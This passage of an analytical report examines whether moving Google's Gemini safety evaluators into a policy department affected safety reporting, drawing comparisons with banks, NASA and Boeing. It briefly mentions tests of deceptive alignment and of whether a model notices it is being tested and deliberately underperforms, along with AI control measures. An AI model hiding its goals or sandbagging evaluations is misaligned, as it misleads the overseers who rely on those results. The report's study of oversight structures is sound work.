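All this happened while King's evaluators worked inside DeepMind, close to the Gemini developers, so being in the laboratory evidently did not guarantee a prompt report. That same month, Meta published a similarly short card for Llama 4, and OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. By then, Meta and OpenAI had dispersed some of their safety teams, while Google had recently moved more responsible-AI researchers into its laboratory, so these different structures do not explain why all three companies published so little.

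### Reports on later Gemini models

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with the next two Pro models and the first two Gemini 4 models. The delay is the time between a model's announcement and the publication of its model card.

| Model | Announced | Model card | Full safety report | Delay | Risk areas tested | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | June 17, 2025 | 22 days | Cyberattacks, autonomy, deceptive alignment and others | Mentioned but not named |
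| 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | November 2025 | 0 days | CBRN, cyberattacks, AI research, manipulation; exploratory work on misalignment | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others |
| 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | February 19, 2026 | None listed by July 2026 | 0 days | Framework then in force had the same areas as for 3 Pro | Not known |
| 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (limited access) | October 13, 2026 | October 2026 | 13 days | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, alignment | Used for at least three areas |
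| 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 (limited access) | Not listed by early November | Not known | At least 8 days | Not known | US government, reportedly |

Most of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which gives only the date of each card's latest update, so an earlier version of the Argon card could have appeared before October 13. The risk areas for 2.5 Pro come from the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT. In the 2.5 Pro entry, "deceptive alignment" means that a model hides goals its developers did not intend.

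Google's reporting improved considerably between the first two models. It published the Gemini 3 Pro card on the day of the release, and Google DeepMind wrote in it that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) followed separately within 12 days of the release. No one has reported a change in the evaluators' reporting line between the two models, so public criticism in the spring and the EU code that Google signed that summer are more likely reasons for the improvement than a reorganization.

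Google then published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but apparently no full report. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report. The rules may have allowed this, since not every later version needs a new full assessment. But Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) called the model the company's most advanced for complex tasks at the time, and readers who wanted full evidence on it had to rely on a report about its predecessor. This also happened while the evaluators were still in DeepMind.

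### Argon and Carbon, the first models after the transfer

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon about a month after the news of the transfer. An AFP article in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), reports that Google at first gave only limited access to the model and withheld it from the general public. On October 13 Google updated the model card and published a post about safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Wider access seems to have begun around the same time.

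Google published the Argon card 13 days after announcing the model but roughly when most users could first try it, so for them the card was on time. The announcement date matters more to someone who wants to know whether Google had tested a powerful model before giving it to anyone outside the company. Google's framework required a full assessment before the first external release, so Google presumably already had the main results when it let the first users in. The 22-day delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse, because the public could use that model throughout.

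Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. About 12 pages cover CBRN weapons, seven cover cyberattacks and 15 cover harmful manipulation, and each of these parts has a section on independent external testing. More than 25 pages cover loss of control, including whether the model speeds up AI research. Google concluded that the research process as a whole had not sped up significantly, though AI was automating some parts of it.

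The report covers both of the AI responsibility team's fields well. It gives more space to the research on manipulation, which looked more at risk in a policy department, than to the weapons tests. It also includes assessments against the lower thresholds that Google added to its framework in April. Another section covers whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, which could make all the other results look too reassuring.

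Page counts are a crude measure, since a section may be long because the results were worrying or because nobody shortened it. The timing also limits what the report can show about the transfer, since it was published only about six weeks after the planned date of the move. The evaluators had probably designed most of the tests while they still worked in DeepMind. The Argon report is better evidence that the move did not immediately disrupt reporting than that the new arrangement works.

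The report has a section on "AI control", meaning ways to limit the harm from a model that might not do what its developers want. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control from any of the three companies up to July 2024. By 2026 Google was describing its own measures in a product document, which a survey of research papers would not cover.

Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa wrote the post about Argon's safety. King, who had announced the stricter framework with Dragan a year earlier, is not on the byline. The change may mean nothing, but King's name on future reports would be one public sign that her group still has a leading role in them.

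Carbon followed Argon by only 28 days. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google at first limited access to selected cybersecurity defenders to gather feedback and improve the model's safeguards before releasing it more widely. On November 10, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. A version of Google's list of model cards whose newest entry was from November 5 did not yet include Carbon. If Google did the same as with Argon, it published the card with the wider release.

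TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an entry in a software directory, says Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. This would give Carbon a check from outside the company, but the directory is a weak source and doesn't describe what the government tested.

The limited releases suggest that safety concerns could still slow a Gemini launch after the transfer, even under pressure to catch up with rivals. It is unclear who recommended the limits. It may have been the evaluators, working from global affairs, or DeepMind's own security staff, since Carbon's first users were people who defend computer systems.

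Google also kept publishing model cards for smaller models. Its list has eight entries dated July or August 2026 and six dated September 1 to November 5. The difference is too small to mean much, and the number of cards depends mainly on how many models Google launches.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

A prompt report is of little use if the testers had too little time. The best-known complaints about rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the launch that May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the week had been enough to complete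 the tests but that this was not the best way to do them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, where they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months to do so, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods.

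OpenAI did not really dispute that testing had become shorter, but argued that less time no longer meant worse tests. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark, such as a fixed set of hacking challenges. It is less convincing for the kind of work described in DeepMind's advert for a chemist, where an expert asks follow-up questions and may need weeks to find an approach that works.

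The dates don't clearly show that reorganizations led to rushed testing. OpenAI rushed the GPT-4o tests before it dissolved Superalignment, and Preparedness, the team responsible for the testing, still had its first leader and its place in the company. Reorganization is a somewhat more plausible explanation for the complaints of 2025, which came after OpenAI had moved that leader and broken up two other teams. But OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, which alone could have shortened the tests.

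### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute uses such evidence to grade AI companies. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Google DeepMind's grade had risen from a C- in July, with no known change in which part of the company its evaluators worked in.

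The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which contains part of the evidence behind the December edition, compares tests at eight companies. It records that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, but concentrated on biological risks and did not test for chemical ones. By contrast, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models. OpenAI said those versions were practically identical to the final ones.

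The index is more useful for comparing companies than for judging a transfer within one. The governance grade covers a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy, which stay the same when 90 people get new managers. The grades also lag behind events. The evidence for Google in November 2025 was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company released Gemini 3 Pro that month. The latest edition came out in July 2026, before the transfer, so it could at best serve as a baseline.

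### Why the counts do not establish a cause

There are too few releases to rule out chance. Four of the models in the table have a known delay, and only Argon came after the transfer. If the transfer had no effect and the delays were random, the newest model would have the longest delay one time in four. Argon's delay is the second longest. Even if the cards for Argon and the next model had both been delayed longer than all three earlier cards, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

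The pace of releases has also increased. Google announced Gemini 3 Pro 238 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Carbon only 28 days after Argon. On such a schedule, evaluators with the same skills and access would have less time for each model. If Google's reports become thinner in 2027, the faster schedule would be an obvious alternative explanation to global affairs.

New laws could hide a decline in the same way. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. A company may therefore keep publishing on time, with reports that look much the same, even if its evaluators hear about new models later than before and test for fewer surprises.

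A comparison with other companies could separate some of these influences. If reports came out later or got shorter throughout the industry, the race between companies would explain this better than Google's reorganization. But OpenAI also rearranged its safety teams in the summer of 2026, so the comparison would rest mainly on Anthropic, and one company is too few for a good control group.

All these counts measure activity more than safety. Evaluators who find a danger early and persuade the developers to remove it may have nothing to publish, and a team can write many papers even if nobody follows its advice. The number of dangerous abilities discovered only after release would be more informative. OpenAI disclosed a similar surprise from internal use in July 2026, and Google could list its own for each Gemini model, along with the date its evaluators first had access to the model. The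 numbers would be small, but each entry would be a case in which evaluators failed to ask the right question in time, as Google's staff feared they would.

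## Studies of risk and compliance departments in other industries

AI companies have released too few comparable models to measure the effect of a new reporting line, but other industries have employed people to check risky work for decades. Researchers have compared risk managers at dozens of banks, and official inquiries have examined how NASA and Boeing organized their safety work. In health care, a government inspector has advised on whether people who look for problems should work for people who defend the organization, a question much like the one Google's transfer raises.

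### Risk managers at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with powerful risk managers took fewer dangerous risks. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which owned 78% of American banking assets in 2007, and searched their filings from 1994 to 2009 for six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole bank: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether that person is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with finance experience and whether the committee meets more often than average.

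They combined the six measures into one index with principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together, so they didn't have to decide which facts mattered most. The index doesn't include whom the risk officer reports to, so one who answers to the chief executive can score the same as one who answers to the board.

Banks that had scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower "tail risk" in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Tail risk is the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the gap between an average bank and one at the edge of the top sixth) had about 11% lower tail risk. Its return on assets was higher by 89% of the average, but profits in those years were probably so low that a small difference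 is a large percentage. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects.

Higher-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that result disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the large holdings of the biggest banks. It is therefore unclear whether, or how, the risk managers protected their banks.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk manager and avoid bad loans, in which case its caution, rather than the manager's power, would explain its smaller losses. Some evidence supports this. Banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

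Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years between 1995 and 2010, which removed lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 13% fall in tail risk the next year, equivalent to an average loss on bad days of 4.1% instead of 4.7%. But a bank that becomes more cautious, for instance after a scare, may both hire a stronger risk manager and cut its risks. They therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank doesn't control what its peers do, so the predicted index should not reflect changes in its own attitude. Higher predicted values still went with lower tail risk. The link also remained when they allowed for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years.

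The prediction from similar banks is clever but not conclusive, because Congress loosened the restrictions on banks' business in 1999, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways that affected their risks directly. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, which seems fair. Their finding also fits earlier research they cite by Keys and colleagues, which found that mortgages defaulted less often when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay.

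The study is a reason to ask about Helen King's rank and the board's involvement at Google. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so having one did not distinguish the banks that came through the crisis well. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, and higher profits mainly with the risk officer's relative pay. Neither measure alone predicted tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, so the split is only suggestive. Still, it is relevant to Google, which put its evaluators under a different executive without, as far as anyone has reported, giving them a new route to the board.

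### Columbia and the money for safety

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

NASA's shuttle programme had to control costs and keep to a schedule, and it paid for the safety staff who were supposed to challenge it. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so a programme with less money got less safety work. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff attended the important meetings during Columbia's final flight but were largely silent.

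NASA had already tried to fix this after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. A presidential commission had recommended a safety office independent of other programmes, with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office within months, but its head did not get that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 government auditors recommended central funding, but NASA never introduced it.

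The investigators now wanted an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body that could grant waivers. Waivers had become routine, and 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew had them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review by NASA. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

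By the same reasoning, the evaluators or another technical group outside Gemini's development should decide whether a model has reached a critical capability level and whether to change an alert threshold. Google's published rules don't assign either decision to anyone by name. Moving the evaluators to global affairs does not by itself give them the authority to make these decisions.

But the investigators also complained that system safety engineering at NASA was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design. One of their models was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force. It has its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, and it follows a launch from the first design requirements until after the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches that Aerospace worked on,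 compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Air Force may also have had fewer failures because it used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

A smaller episode in the inquiry resembles Google's transfer more closely. Boeing, a shuttle contractor, had recently moved the job of predicting debris damage from a team in California to its Houston office. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that moves of this kind would increase risk through the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The programme made a transition plan but didn't complete it. On Columbia's last flight, the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California for the first time. They used a computer model on debris 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for, and nobody called the California team for help.

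Google moved the evaluators along with their work, so it should have kept more expertise than Boeing did. That advantage will shrink if evaluators resign, as Boeing's engineers in effect did by staying in California. Boeing's move also shows that a company can foresee a danger, write a plan for it and still fail to carry out the plan.

NASA agreed in its follow-up review that its safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. It then created independent engineering capacity, according to BTW Media, a minor outlet. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before it flew again. When the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA paused flights for another redesign.

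The shuttle made 22 flights after the Columbia accident without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that it had become safer. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, 22 safe flights in a row would happen about two times in three. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank, so even a longer safe run would not have established that the new authority was responsible.

### Boeing's reporting lines on paper

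After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture and of its employees who act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). More than 1,000 Boeing employees have this role, which lets them inspect aircraft, witness tests and approve designs. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to judge its work as the FAA would. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of this group from its design engineers and business units.

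The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, was based on over 250 interviews and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. The panel found that the restructuring had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, which is modest evidence that a change in reporting line can help. But managers could still punish people through their pay or their place in the order for furloughs (periods of unpaid leave).

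More than two years after the change, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel wrote that their reporting line had changed only "on paper", and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Boeing also involved the company supervisors who controlled these engineers' pay and careers in the annual check of their work for the FAA. The equivalent question for Google's evaluators is who now writes their performance reviews and whether developers have any say in them.

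The separation may also have impeded communication. Some employees told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with the people who did the FAA's work, and others said that colleagues had mistaken heated technical discussions for interference. In some parts of the company, engineers with FAA duties could not openly exchange information with designers while a design was still being developed. Google's staff feared a similar problem, but at Boeing the rules against interference seem to have been part of the cause. Evaluators and developers need to be able to argue without worrying about a complaint.

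The panel also described how earlier reorganizations had weakened Boeing's expertise in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, these specialists worked closely with pilots and engineers around Seattle, and the panel called their work on cockpits the gold standard. Their influence later declined as Boeing reorganized, decentralized, cut staff and moved its headquarters. By the time of the review, the company was trying to rebuild the group. The panel doesn't separate the effect of the moves from that of the job cuts, but the case suggests that such losses can build up over several changes, even if none looks disastrous.

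The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was still tracking their completion in September 2024. According to a hearing statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA had also cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days, and interference was still occurring. The panel could not determine whether Boeing's reforms had worked because the company gave it no figures on their effects when asked.

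### Compliance officers and the general counsel

American hospitals and other health care businesses employ compliance officers to make sure they follow the law, for example when they bill government insurance programmes. In November 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published the voluntary *General Compliance Program Guidance*, which says that the compliance officer should neither lead nor report to the legal or financial department.

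Suppose a hospital's compliance officer suspects that a clinic has billed the government for treatments it never gave. The officer wants to find out how long this has gone on and tell the board. The general counsel, whose job is to defend the hospital, may prefer a narrower inquiry with fewer written findings that could turn up in a lawsuit. Both are doing their jobs properly. But if the counsel also sets the officer's budget and bonus, the counsel will probably get the narrower inquiry.

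The HHS OIG recommends that the compliance officer report either directly to the board or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. It also recommends that the board meet the officer at least quarterly and set aside time to talk without other managers present. The officer should have the authority to see any relevant document and interview anyone in the organization.

Many organizations apparently already kept compliance separate from legal counsel. Kusserow (2023) reported in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* that legal counsel still oversaw the compliance officer in 15% of organizations. According to Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the government already required this separation in most corporate integrity agreements, the binding promises that health care companies make when they settle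 accusations such as fraud. *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG* notes that for other companies, no clear legal rule prevents one person from holding both jobs.

The inspector general's office drew on more than 25 years of monitoring such agreements, so its advice deserves some weight. But the guidance does not compare how often organizations with different reporting lines broke the law. One can also argue for putting compliance under the lawyers, who understand the rules and can keep some investigations confidential.

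Google's global affairs department resembles a general counsel's office in that it defends the company to outsiders, so the guidance would count against the transfer if it applied to AI. It would also count against the old arrangement, because it advises compliance officers to keep some distance from the services their organization delivers, which in Google's case include Gemini. Under the guidance, King would report to Pichai and meet regularly with Alphabet's board. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI would not meet the standard either, because its head reported to an executive in charge of legal and policy work.

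### How far the comparison carries

Ellul and Yerramilli could study 72 banks over 16 years because public companies must disclose their top executives' pay, and because bank losses show up in share prices and loan records. A similar index for AI companies could cover the rank of the chief evaluator and the experience of the board's safety committee. It would be useful as a checklist long before it could be used to predict anything, because there are only a handful of these companies, some publish little about either subject, and there is no agreed way to count the harm from their models.

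Aviation safety staff also have legal support that AI evaluators lack. Boeing can't sell a new type of airliner without certification, and the employees who approve designs for the FAA exercise the government's authority. Google's evaluators have no such delegated authority, and the laws that require Google to assess severe risks don't require a regulator to approve each model. Boeing employees could face retaliation even with this support. AI evaluators, who have less of it, may be more exposed, especially if a manager can end their work by changing priorities, without punishing anyone.

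Google's evaluators may face less pressure than the shuttle's safety staff did. The NASA programme managers who paid directly for safety work also had shuttles to launch, whereas global affairs has no model to launch. If the evaluators' budget now comes from global affairs, the transfer has removed one of the conflicts that the Columbia investigators described, or only part of it if DeepMind still pays for their computing power. Google has not published who funds the evaluators' budget or their computing power.

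The biggest difference is that compliance officers can learn more from a distance than AI evaluators can. An officer who suspects false billing can ask for five years of invoices and find most of what they need there. The right to see any document would help an AI evaluator less, because developers may not have written down much of what they know about an unfinished model.
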